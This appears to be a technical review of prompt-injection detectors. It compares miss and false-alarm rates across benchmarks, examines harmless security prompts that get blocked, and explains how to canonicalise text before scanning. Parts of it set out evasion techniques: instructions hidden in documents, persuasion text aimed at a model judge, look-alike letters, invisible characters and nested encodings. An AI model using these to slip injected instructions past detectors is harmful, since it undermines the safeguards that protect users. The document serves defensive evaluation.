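With 1,000 attacks, a false-alarm rate of 1% has the lowest cost of the four. With 100 attacks, that rate is slightly worse than having no detector, and 0.1% is best.

Jacob and colleagues set these thresholds on the same data they used for evaluation, and say they should have used separate data. They also showed that a threshold can give a different false-alarm rate on another kind of harmless text. They trained one version of the detector without chatbot conversations and set it to flag 0.05% of harmless application prompts. It flagged 0.32% of harmless conversations, compared with 0.06% for a version trained with conversations.

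### Keeping the threshold when the attacks change

In the preprint *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested how often three detectors miss attacks when the attacks change but the threshold stays fixed. The detectors were ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts. That is about four prompts, so each threshold depended on only a few scores. The thresholds were 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard and 0.021 for the smaller one.

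Biswas then applied these thresholds to jailbreaks and to documents with an added instruction. The documents and instructions came from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and other content. Some instructions insert scams or misinformation, and others change the form of the model's answer, for example by having it translate the text. Biswas left out BIPIA's requests for ordinary tasks, such as recommending a book, because a detector is arguably right to score them as harmless.

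Each cell in the table gives the miss rate, followed by the false-alarm rate on harmless inputs of the same kind.

| Attacks | Number of attacks / harmless inputs | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | 263 / 399 | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% |
| Harmful content in documents | 60 / 778 | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% |
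| Changes to the answer, in documents | 150 / 778 | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 396 / 398 | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% |

The miss rates range from 1% to 97%. All three detectors missed more than half of the direct attacks even before anything changed. They did much better on jailbreaks, which Biswas considers close to what their developers built them to catch. They also falsely flagged between 13% and 46% of a further set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections.

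False alarms also rose. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents but only 31% to 35% of those with an attack, so in this data a flagged document was slightly more likely to be harmless than an unflagged one.

Biswas traced many of the misses to the wording of the instructions. Prompt Guard gave near-zero scores to instructions that contained nothing harmful, whether they stood alone or in a document. ProtectAI-v2 gave such instructions an average score of 0.523 alone and 0.070 inside a document. Meaningless padding of the same length did not lower the score, so the extra length did not explain the drop.

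Another possible cause is that the detectors process only the first 512 tokens, and Biswas placed each instruction at the end of its document. Biswas rejects this explanation, citing 250 inputs with a median length of 19 tokens and a maximum of 206. But 19 tokens is very short for an email with an added instruction, and BIPIA contains exactly 250 attack strings, so Biswas may have measured the bare instructions instead of the full documents. If so, some of the missed attacks may have been cut off before the detectors processed them.

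Biswas also ran the document attacks on two small open language models, where 41% and 43% of the attacks worked. The attacks that the two larger detectors missed were about as likely to work as the ones they caught, so nearly six in ten of the missed attacks would have failed against these models. Many of the successful attacks only changed the language or format of an answer, which usually does far less damage than leaking a file. In a further test, a language model reworded attacks. The detectors missed more of the reworded attacks, but those attacks were also less likely to work.

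Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, also found low recall on injections hidden in external content. ProtectAI-v2 caught 8% of them with a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Fomin then trained new detectors on a language model's activations. In the main example, AUROC was 0.996 on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 on prompts from a dataset left out of training.

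### How confident the misses were

A detector's score may affect more than the decision to block. An application might treat a score of 0.001 as a stronger assurance of safety than a score of 0.02, even if both are below the threshold. Biswas therefore measured the severity of the misses:

severity = the average of 1 − p over all missed attacks,

where p is the detector's stated probability of an attack. A severity near 1 means that the detector rated the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. It stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and every type of attack with at least ten misses.

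This result is largely due to the low thresholds, as Biswas acknowledges. A missed attack must score below the threshold t, so severity is at least 1 − t. For the larger Prompt Guard, that minimum is 0.996. If its missed attacks had been spread evenly between zero and the threshold, severity would have been 0.998. The measured values were 0.998 and 0.999, so severity here reflects little more than the tiny threshold. For ProtectAI-v2, an even spread would give 0.986, and the measured values of 0.993 to 0.999 show that its missed attacks were concentrated near zero.

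The average score over all attacks, caught and missed, is more informative because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The larger Prompt Guard's average was about 0.003 on the 150 attacks that change the answer. At a threshold of 0.5, it could have caught at most one of them, since two scores of 0.5 or more would have raised the average above 0.006.

### Why calibration error hides these misses

Expected calibration error is the usual check on a detector's probabilities. It groups inputs into bins by score and measures the gap between each bin's average score and the share of its inputs that are attacks. It then averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of inputs.

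Ordinary calibration error can be small simply because attacks are rare. For the larger Prompt Guard on documents with harmful content, it was 0.062, but only 60 of the 838 inputs (7.2%) were attacks. A detector that gave every input a score of zero would catch no attacks, yet its error would be only 0.072. With one attack per thousand inputs, its error would be 0.001.

Biswas also calculated an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone, which is the average of 1 − p over all 60 attacks, including the ones the detector caught. The detector caught 47 of them, its best result on any of the document attacks, because the threshold of 0.004 was low enough to flag even very low scores. The scores were far too low to read as probabilities in this test, but 0.907 doesn't measure how many attacks the detector missed.

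A high error on attacks alone doesn't prove poor calibration either. If 7% of inputs are attacks, a detector that gives every input a score of 0.07 is perfectly calibrated, yet its error on attacks alone is 0.93. An operator needs the miss rate at the chosen threshold as well as either measure of calibration.

Other studies have found that accurate detectors can produce unreliable probabilities. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), the WildGuard detector had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts but a calibration error of 34.9%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also counts wrong decisions made with more than 90% confidence. This measures confident errors more directly than calibration error does, but it combines misses with false alarms.

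### Overlapping scores and misplaced thresholds

A detector can miss attacks because they score no higher than harmless inputs, in which case no threshold can separate them. It can also score most attacks above most harmless inputs but still miss them because the threshold is too high, which recalibration can fix.

To tell these problems apart, Biswas reset the thresholds so that each detector flagged 1% of the harmless inputs in the set under test.

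| Detector and attacks | Misses at the original threshold | Misses at the retuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2, harmful content in documents | 65.0% | 98.3% |
| ProtectAI-v2, changes to the answer | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), harmful content in documents | 21.7% | 68.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), changes to the answer | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M), changes to the answer | 96.7% | 100.0% |

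Retuning the thresholds to allow 1% false alarms on documents raised the miss rates, because the original thresholds had allowed far more. On attacks that change the answer, the detectors' AUROCs were between 0.42 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance level. The scores for these attacks and for harmless documents overlap too much for any threshold to separate them usefully.

The larger Prompt Guard did better on harmful content, with an AUROC of 0.894, so the choice of threshold still matters there. Suppose a service screens a million documents, including 1,000 attacks, at a cost ratio of 100. The original threshold would cost about 167,000, which is more than having no detector. The retuned threshold would cost about 78,000, even though it misses three times as many attacks. If 10,000 of the documents were attacks, the original threshold would be better.

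*Beyond AUROC* found the same trade-off for a jailbreak detector that reads a model's activations. Its threshold allowed a 5% false-alarm rate on curated prompts, but the rate on real users' prompts was 12% to 27%, depending on the model. On one model, resetting the threshold to reduce false alarms on real users' prompts cut average recall from 96.5% to 57.0%.

Biswas used a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge whether an input contained an injection, and found that its threshold was too high. The model missed 80.5% of attacks that change the answer, despite an AUROC of 0.909 on them. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, a tenth of the intended rate, so a lower threshold could have caught more attacks within the 1% limit. Biswas does not report how many more, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the number would be large.

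*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* suggests that poor calibration may explain why some detectors with a high AUROC catch few attacks at low false-alarm rates. It mentions a possible remedy, temperature scaling, which divides all of a detector's logits by the same number. This leaves the inputs ranked in the same order, so it can't change recall at a given false-alarm rate on the same data, but it can make the probabilities easier to use with the cost rule.

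### Good ranking with zero recall

OpenAI's prompt-injection guardrail uses a language model to check whether an agent's tool calls, and the data they return, fit the user's request. OpenAI's documentation reports a test on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a problem the guardrail should flag. With gpt-4.1-nano, the guardrail had an AUROC of 0.9431 but a recall of 0.000 at a 1% false-alarm rate. With the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, recall at the same rate was 0.986.

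At the 1% false-alarm limit, gpt-4.1-nano catches no attacks, but it performs much better just above that limit. The documentation gives its precision as 0.982 at 80% recall, which implies 400 correct flags and about 7 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of roughly 1.5%. The 1% limit allows only 5 false alarms. The model probably gives the same top score to many attacks and a few harmless conversations, so no threshold can flag those attacks without also flagging those conversations.

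At 80% recall and 1.5% false alarms, the total cost in the million-prompt example would be about 35,000, compared with 100,000 with no detector. *Beyond AUROC* reports a similar jump in recall on one family of jailbreaks, from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Recall at a single false-alarm rate can therefore mislead as much as AUROC, so a developer should also check recall at false-alarm rates slightly above and below the chosen limit.

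### What a low score is worth

At Biswas's original thresholds, the larger Prompt Guard let through 1.0% of jailbreaks and 83.4% of the harmless prompts in the same set, so the odds that a prompt was a jailbreak were about 80 times lower if it passed. It let through 69.3% of attacks that change the answer and 85.5% of harmless documents, so passing lowered the odds of such an attack by only about a fifth. Passing ProtectAI-v2 slightly raised those odds.

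Suppose the larger Prompt Guard gives a document a score of 0.002, which is a logit of −6.2, and another detector gives it a probability of 98%, which is a logit of +4. A system that averaged the two logits would get −1.1 and pass the document. But if a pass from Prompt Guard lowers the odds of an attack by only a fifth, it should subtract about 0.2 from the other detector's logit.

A confident low score from one of these detectors should not cancel another detector's alarm unless tests show that the low-scoring detector reliably catches that kind of attack. This is an inference, because Biswas did not test detectors in combination.

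One of Biswas's experiments supports this. Adding text to the attacks to persuade the language-model judge that they were safe raised the judge's miss rate from 71% to 81%. The same text lowered the larger Prompt Guard's miss rate from 56% to 4%, probably because it resembled an injection. If the judge's low scores had cancelled Prompt Guard's alarms, the persuasion would have worked against both.

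### Detectors on agents' tool outputs

*Passing the Test You Trained On*, from October 2026, tested fifteen released detectors on the text that tools return to an agent, such as calendar entries and bank records. It used two simulated agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. For each task, the study ran the correct sequence of tool calls without a language model, which produced outputs certain to be harmless. It then planted attacks in the data, ran the calls again and counted an output as injected if it changed.

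The table shows six of the detectors. The recall figures use a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on each benchmark. The task figures show how many harmless tasks had at least one flagged output at the default threshold of 0.5. The two sets of figures are therefore for different operating points.

| Detector | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Harmless tasks flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks flagged, τ-bench |
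|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 69.1% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% | 20.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% | 67.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The fifteen detectors' recall on AgentDojo ranged from 0.5% to 82.2%, and they flagged an output in 0% to 97.9% of harmless tasks, depending on the detector. If an application stopped a task whenever the detector flagged something, ProtectAI-v2 at its default threshold would stop more than two-thirds of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. An AgentDojo task has about 3.5 tool outputs on average, so a 1% false-alarm rate per output would affect only about 3.5% of tasks if the errors were independent, but ProtectAI-v2 detects almost no attacks at that rate.

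The larger Prompt Guard did far better on AgentDojo than Biswas's results suggest. Its recall on BIPIA in the same study was only 10.4%, so the difference comes mainly from the attacks. AgentDojo's attacks are explicit commands to the model, much like direct injections, while many of BIPIA's read like ordinary requests. Biswas's results therefore show that Prompt Guard is weak against certain kinds of instruction, not that it misses most attacks hidden in external data.

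Training data explains some of the other differences. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, and it caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA but 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its training data also included most of the attack texts that the study planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those texts and 55.8% of the outputs containing attacks absent from its training data. Horizon-Labs' developers trained it on attacks planted in documents and tool responses, and the study found no attack text from either agent benchmark in the five training datasets it checked.

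The detectors ranked similarly by false-alarm rate on the two agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation for recall was only 0.28. A developer can therefore learn more from one benchmark about a detector's false alarms than about its misses. All the attacks came from published collections, and according to the study, recall would probably be lower against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

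Some false alarms came from the format of the tool outputs. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a harmless message confirming a password change. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and leaving only the values cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate at the default threshold from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in recall. But with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the attacks.

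## PIDS-Bench: harmless prompts blocked because they resemble attacks

PIGuard gave a harmless password confirmation the highest possible score, although it was designed to reduce false alarms. Its developers had noticed that detectors often flag harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced a detector trained to handle such sentences, along with NotInject, a test set of 339 of them. The peer-reviewed version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), renamed the detector PIGuard.

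### Trigger words

To build NotInject, Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise discarded the irrelevant ones, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless prompts around these words, 113 with one of them, 113 with two and 113 with three. The researchers reviewed every prompt.

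The table shows false alarms on NotInject, and recall averaged over two sets of attacks.

| Detector | False alarms on NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

NotInject contains only harmless prompts. Li and Liu describe an accuracy below 60% on it as close to random guessing, but a detector that flags nothing would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 came close to 100% while missing most attacks, so a NotInject score means little without the detector's recall on attacks.

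Li and Liu attribute these false alarms to a shortcut that detectors learn from certain words to a verdict. When they gave ProtectAI-v2 a question about ignoring a warning in some code, the model put most of its attention weight on the word "ignore". Its false-alarm rate also rose from 23.9% on prompts with one trigger word to 54.0% on prompts with three. Newer safety models are less sensitive to trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the Granite model's rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%, and two other models flagged none of the prompts.

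However, the prompts with more trigger words also cover different subjects. Everyday questions make up 58 of the prompts with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41, so some of the increase may come from the topic. PromptGuard's result is even weaker evidence about trigger words, because PromptGuard also flagged 93.3% of the harmless prompts in WildGuard, an ordinary safety benchmark.

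Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested the explanation more directly. They inserted either a trigger word or a technical term of similar length into the same harmless prompt. A single trigger word raised false refusals by up to 50%, while the technical terms had no such effect. They also found that some language models trained to resist injections used position as a shortcut, often refusing the second of two harmless tasks because it came later in the prompt.

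### Prompts from public sources

A language model wrote all of NotInject's prompts from a word list. PIDS-Bench includes 872 hard negatives that Shire and Kim took from three public collections, 664 of them from real chatbot conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They chose these prompts by topic, such as security, system prompts or model behaviour, not by whether a detector had flagged them. Another 600 prompts, written for the benchmark, imitate the language of attacks more closely. They include security lessons, analyses of attacks and harmless role-play.

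Mislabelled attacks are unlikely to explain many of the false alarms. One of the researchers checked 200 of the 1,472 prompts and judged three not clearly harmless. A second reviewer, who could not see the first set of labels, agreed on all but one.

Shire and Kim tested four released detectors and three that they trained on the same 27,093 examples, using five random seeds for each of the three. One of the trained detectors is a logistic regression on single words and word pairs. The other two, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, are small language models fine-tuned to classify prompts. Shire and Kim fixed all thresholds before the stress tests, using validation data for their own detectors and the default of 0.5 for the released ones. The table uses a threshold of 0.5 for every detector. The F1 scores, explained below, come from a held-out test set where 53% of the inputs are attacks.

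| Detector | F1 on held-out data | False alarms, public prompts | False alarms, curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

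DeBERTa had the highest F1 and flagged only 1.2% of the ordinary harmless prompts in the held-out data, but it flagged 31.4% of the public security-related prompts, or about 274 of the 872.

Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes these false alarms, because the detectors they trained flagged more hard negatives than Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, which they class as general safety models. The evidence for this is mixed. ProtectAI-v2, another detector trained on injections, flagged fewer public prompts than either safety model. The safety models also caught fewer than half of the attacks in the held-out data, and a detector that flags few prompts will usually raise fewer false alarms.

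### What F1 leaves out

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + misses).

The score equals 1 if the detector makes no errors. On the 3,918 held-out inputs, DeBERTa's score of 0.988 corresponds to about 23 false alarms and 26 misses.

An average over ordinary prompts can't reveal a problem with a kind of prompt that rarely appears among them. Suppose 5% of the harmless test inputs had been security-related prompts like the public ones. DeBERTa would have raised about 51 false alarms instead of 23, but its F1 would have fallen only from 0.988 to 0.982, a difference few readers would notice in a table of results.

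F1 also doesn't show whether a detector's errors are missed attacks or false alarms. DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.889 on a test of specialised subjects, but it missed more than half of the attacks phrased in programming terms. On legal text, it caught 99% of attacks but flagged about 25% of the harmless passages.

Maximising F1 also implies a choice about how to weigh misses against false alarms. The denominator of F1 is the number of flagged inputs plus the number of attacks. Flagging one more input, with probability p of being an attack, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.988, the cutoff is 0.494, which gives a miss and a false alarm almost equal weight.

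If a threshold was tuned on data that is about half attacks, keeping it for traffic with one attack per thousand prompts implies that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Why moving the threshold did not help

Shire and Kim then tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for the three detectors they had trained, looking for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the held-out data and flagged no more than 10% of the public prompts. None of the detectors met both targets with any of the five seeds. Among settings that met the F1 target, the lowest average false-alarm rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the logistic regression and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

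Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other, as with the overlapping scores in Biswas's tests. If a harmless question scores higher than a fifth of all attacks, any threshold that lets it through will also let those attacks through.

DeBERTa also made its mistakes with high confidence. With one seed, 62.8% of the hard negatives scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, so moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would change the decision on only about 5% of them. This helps explain why error rates stayed similar across the five seeds even though the thresholds chosen on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

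Better calibration would not help either, because temperature scaling leaves the ranking of prompts unchanged. It halved DeBERTa's calibration error, but the detector still flagged 38.3% of all hard negatives at a threshold of 0.5.

The result depends on the F1 target. On this test set, an F1 of 0.95 requires a recall of at least 90%, even with no false alarms. When Shire and Kim dropped the F1 target and picked thresholds using the hard negatives, DistilBERT could keep its false-alarm rate at or below 10% on the whole hard-negative set, with a recall of about 79%. An operator with a low cost ratio might accept that recall.

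The spacing of the thresholds may matter too. Shire and Kim chose thresholds on the validation data in steps of 0.002. If the full search used the same steps, it tested no threshold between 0.998 and 1. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the first PromptGuard's threshold to 0.99988 to bring its false alarms down to 1%, so a useful threshold can lie in that range.

### Precision when attacks are rare

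At the threshold chosen on validation data, the published precision figures imply that DeBERTa flags an attack about 75 times as often as an ordinary harmless prompt. If there are h harmless prompts for every attack, its precision is

75 / (75 + h).

For DistilBERT, the corresponding number is about 39. These two values reproduce all of Shire and Kim's precision figures.

| Harmless prompts to attacks | h | DeBERTa's precision | DistilBERT's precision |
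|---|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 9 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99:1 | 99 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 999:1 | 999 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

DeBERTa's precision falls from 89.3% to 7.0%, although its error rates stay the same. Even 7.0% is well above the 1% needed to justify automatic blocking at a cost ratio of 100.

But the factor of 75 applies to ordinary prompts. DeBERTa flags attacks only about three times as often as it flags the public security-related prompts. If an application's harmless prompts were all like those, and one prompt in a thousand were an attack, DeBERTa's precision would be 3 / (3 + 999), or about 0.3%. At a cost ratio of 100, blocking the prompts DeBERTa flags would do more harm than good unless attacks made up more than about one prompt in 300.

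### Training on hard negatives

If a threshold can't separate these prompts from attacks, the detector has to learn to rank them differently. The usual method is to add hard negatives to its training data. Li and Liu trained a detector normally, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any that the detector flagged had to be a shortcut it had learned. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts using the flagged tokens, and retrained the detector from scratch with these prompts included.

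False alarms on NotInject fell by nearly two-thirds, from 35.7% to 12.7%, and recall rose slightly. But GPT-4o-mini had written both the new training prompts and NotInject, each time by working one to three suspicious words into a sentence. On a separate set of hard negatives from the PINT benchmark, false alarms fell by only about a quarter, from 12.1% to 8.9%.

Adding more hard negatives reduced false alarms but also led to more misses. With 500, the detector caught 80.6% of attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 25.4% on NotInject. With 2,000, it caught 71.1% and had a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. Li and Liu call their method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", which is accurate only for some amounts of added data.

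In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) saw a larger improvement when they trained on NotInject itself. Their detector's false-alarm rate on NotInject fell from 65.2% to 0.6%, while its F1 on the BIPIA benchmark fell from 0.770 to 0.730. Because the NotInject training and test prompts came from the same small collection, we can't infer from the lower false-alarm rate how the detector would treat other harmless prompts.

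PIDS-Bench allows that comparison because its hard negatives come from two kinds of source. Shire and Kim added 419 curated hard negatives, none of which appeared in the tests, to the training data and retrained their two language-model detectors.

| Detector and test prompts | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, curated | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, public | 31.4% | 31.0% |
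| DistilBERT, curated | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, public | 46.1% | 39.0% |

False alarms on the curated prompts almost disappeared, but DeBERTa's false-alarm rate on public prompts barely changed. DistilBERT's fell by 7 percentage points, but with only five seeds that drop could be due to chance. Using 100, 200 or 300 of the added prompts instead of all 419 made no consistent difference on the public set. DeBERTa's combined rate fell from 38.3% to 18.4%, which is misleading on its own because almost all the improvement was on the curated prompts. F1 rose only from 0.988 to 0.989.

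This is probably because the added prompts resembled the curated test prompts but not the public ones. The detectors could learn to recognise one style of harmless writing about security without learning to tell a discussion of an attack from an attempt at one. The public prompts are more varied, and some give the model direct instructions. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that contain an explicit construction such as "act as a", compared with 24.7% of the rest. Only about a fifth of the public prompts contain such a construction, so most of DeBERTa's false alarms on that set came from prompts without one.

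The false-alarm rate also varied with the source of the prompt. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. The training data included prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but none from LMSYS-Chat-1M. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the harmless training prompts taken from public collections, whereas the LMSYS prompts are in users' own words, so the detectors may have learned to treat unpolished text as a sign of an attack. That can't be the whole explanation, because DistilBERT flagged less than 3% of harmless medical, financial and programming texts from outside sources.

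Shire and Kim did not test hard negatives drawn from public conversations, which might work better. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) report in *CAPTURE* that a detector trained on examples generated for particular contexts missed fewer attacks, raised fewer false alarms and also did well on outside benchmarks. An operator can check for the same weakness by keeping one source of harmless prompts out of training and measuring false alarms on it.

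### Who is blocked

Shire and Kim built these sets to provoke false alarms, so DeBERTa's 31.4% rate doesn't mean it would block a third of ordinary traffic. The prompts are also all single messages in English. To estimate a real false-alarm rate, an operator would need to know what share of an application's harmless prompts resemble those in the sets. If the share were 5%, DeBERTa's overall rate would rise from 1.2% to about 2.8%.

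Even a small share of prompts like those in the public set can concentrate false alarms on a few people. Suppose 1% of harmless prompts come from security staff and resemble that set. The overall false-alarm rate would be about 1.5%, close to 1.2%, but the security staff would receive a fifth of all false alarms. Someone who sent 20 such prompts in a day could expect about six blocks.

Teachers who explain how injections work and developers who build defences would have the same problem. The logistic regression scored a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking at 0.850. Its strongest signs of an attack include the words "tool", "system" and "instructions", which developers use constantly. A simple list of keyword rules did even worse, catching 3.5% of the attacks in the held-out data but flagging 22.9% of the hard negatives.

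The way developers' software formats text may also trigger false alarms. When Shire and Kim placed a sample of the hard negatives inside JSON, a common data format, DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of them. It flagged 91.8% with an official-looking instruction in front. The legal passages that DistilBERT flagged came from human rights cases and had nothing to do with computer security, so lawyers could be affected too.

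An operator could set a higher threshold for prompts that look like security work, but Shire and Kim warn that attackers could imitate whatever feature triggers it. Limiting the higher threshold to verified accounts, much like Anthropic's access programmes for vetted organisations, would make this harder, but it would not protect a security analyst who pastes in a document containing a real injection.

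## Canonicalising text before it is scanned

Shire and Kim also tested detectors on attacks with altered characters. Computers store text as numbers, and many different sequences of numbers look alike on a screen or carry the same message. These attacks can work because a detector that recognises one sequence may give another a low score, even though the language model behind it can still follow the instruction.

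Canonicalisation converts variants of the same text into one standard form, so the detector only has to recognise that form.

### Decoding before checking

Software developers faced this problem long before prompt injection. Suppose a website blocks access to a file called "résumé", and a visitor requests `r%C3%A9sum%C3%A9`, the same name encoded for a web address. If the site checks the request against its list of forbidden names before decoding it, it finds no match and sends the file.

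The Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's catalogue of software flaws, lists this mistake, validating input before canonicalising it, as CWE-180. Programs can avoid it by decoding the input first and then checking the result. A related entry, CWE-174, covers programs that decode the same data twice, which can undo a check made in between. Web application firewalls already work this way. Many rules in the Core Rule Set specify the decoding steps that the firewall must apply to a request before looking for a match.

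The rule is harder to apply to language models. A firewall can copy the way a file server decodes names because that process is fixed and documented, but a language model has no such specification. It may follow an encoded instruction that no program has decoded, and it may do so on one attempt but not the next. A canonicalisation pipeline for prompts can therefore only approximate what the model will read. About 9% of the injections in Shire and Kim's main dataset rely on encodings or substituted characters, though that share reflects how they assembled the data and may not match real traffic.

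### Unicode forms

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, encodes "é" either as a single character or as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. "Résumé" therefore has six characters in the first form and eight in the second, and a program that compares them character by character treats them as different words.

Normalization Form C (NFC) removes this difference. It joins each letter to its accent wherever Unicode has a single character for the pair, so both spellings end up with six characters. It merges only sequences that Unicode defines as the same text.

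A broader form, NFKC, also replaces characters that Unicode keeps separate mainly for formatting or for compatibility with older systems. These include the fullwidth Latin letters used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters. If "résumé" arrives in fullwidth letters, NFKC turns them into ordinary ones, while NFC leaves them unchanged. NFKC can also change what a text means. For example, it turns 10² into 102.

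### Look-alike letters

Neither form turns the Cyrillic letter "е" into the Latin "e", although most fonts draw them identically. Unicode normalises characters by their identity, not their shape. A fullwidth "r" is the letter r in a different width, so Unicode records the ordinary "r" as its equivalent. The Cyrillic "е" belongs to another alphabet, and Unicode doesn't record the Latin letter as its equivalent. If it did, normalisation would corrupt ordinary Russian, for example by turning "сор", meaning litter, into the English word "cop".

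A pipeline therefore needs a separate table of look-alike characters. Unicode publishes one for spotting misleading names, and intends the converted text only for comparison, not display. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) used their own table in a detector of AI-written text. They say that Unicode decomposition cannot repair Cyrillic, Greek or fullwidth characters. This is true of Cyrillic and Greek, but Unicode's compatibility forms do convert fullwidth letters.

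The order of normalisation and look-alike replacement affects whether a word matches. If someone writes the first "é" of "résumé" as a Cyrillic "е" followed by a separate accent, NFC can't join the two, because Unicode has no single character for that pair. The look-alike table then replaces the Cyrillic letter with a Latin "e", but the accent is still separate, so the word doesn't match until NFC is applied a second time. Applying the table first doesn't fully solve the problem, because a table that lists only plain letters will miss a Greek or Cyrillic letter already joined to an accent. A safer sequence separates the accents, applies the table and then applies NFC.

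### Invisible characters

Some characters are invisible. A zero-width space marks a place where a line may break, joiners control whether neighbouring letters connect, and directional marks help lay out text that mixes Hebrew or Arabic with English. An invisible character inside "résumé" leaves the word unchanged on screen but splits it for a program. Mady and colleagues delete every character in Unicode's "format" category, which includes all of these.

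Deleting invisible characters can hide an attack from the detector if the application scans the cleaned copy but sends the original to the model. Some invisible characters correspond to letters, and a model may be able to read a message written in them. The application can avoid this problem by converting those characters into the visible letters they stand for and deleting only the ones that carry no content.

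A neural detector is sensitive to such small changes because it processes text as tokens. Mady and colleagues found that look-alike letters broke words into fragments, so a sample of text took 3.4 to 4.1 times as many tokens, depending on the model. A detector that processes only the first 512 tokens would then cover only as much text as normally fits into about 125 to 150 tokens.

A tokeniser may also canonicalise text. The version of DistilBERT that Shire and Kim trained uses one that lowercases text and strips accents before splitting it. A developer needs to know about such hidden steps because the model that the detector protects may not apply them.

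### Decoding until nothing changes

The remaining steps reverse encodings that replace characters with codes. The table lists variants of the example word and the step that restores the original from each one.

| How the word arrives | Step that restores it |
|---|---|
| Plain "e" followed by a separate accent | NFC |
| Fullwidth letters | NFKC |
| A Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one | Look-alike table |
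| An invisible character between two letters | Removal |
| `r%C3%A9sum%C3%A9` | URL decoding |
| `r&eacute;sum&eacute;` | HTML decoding |
| `csOpc3Vtw6k=` | Base64 decoding |

Encodings can be nested. If a program applies URL encoding twice, the word becomes `r%25C3%25A9sum%25C3%25A9`. One round of decoding produces the form in the table, and a second restores the word. The pipeline therefore repeats its steps until a complete pass changes nothing.

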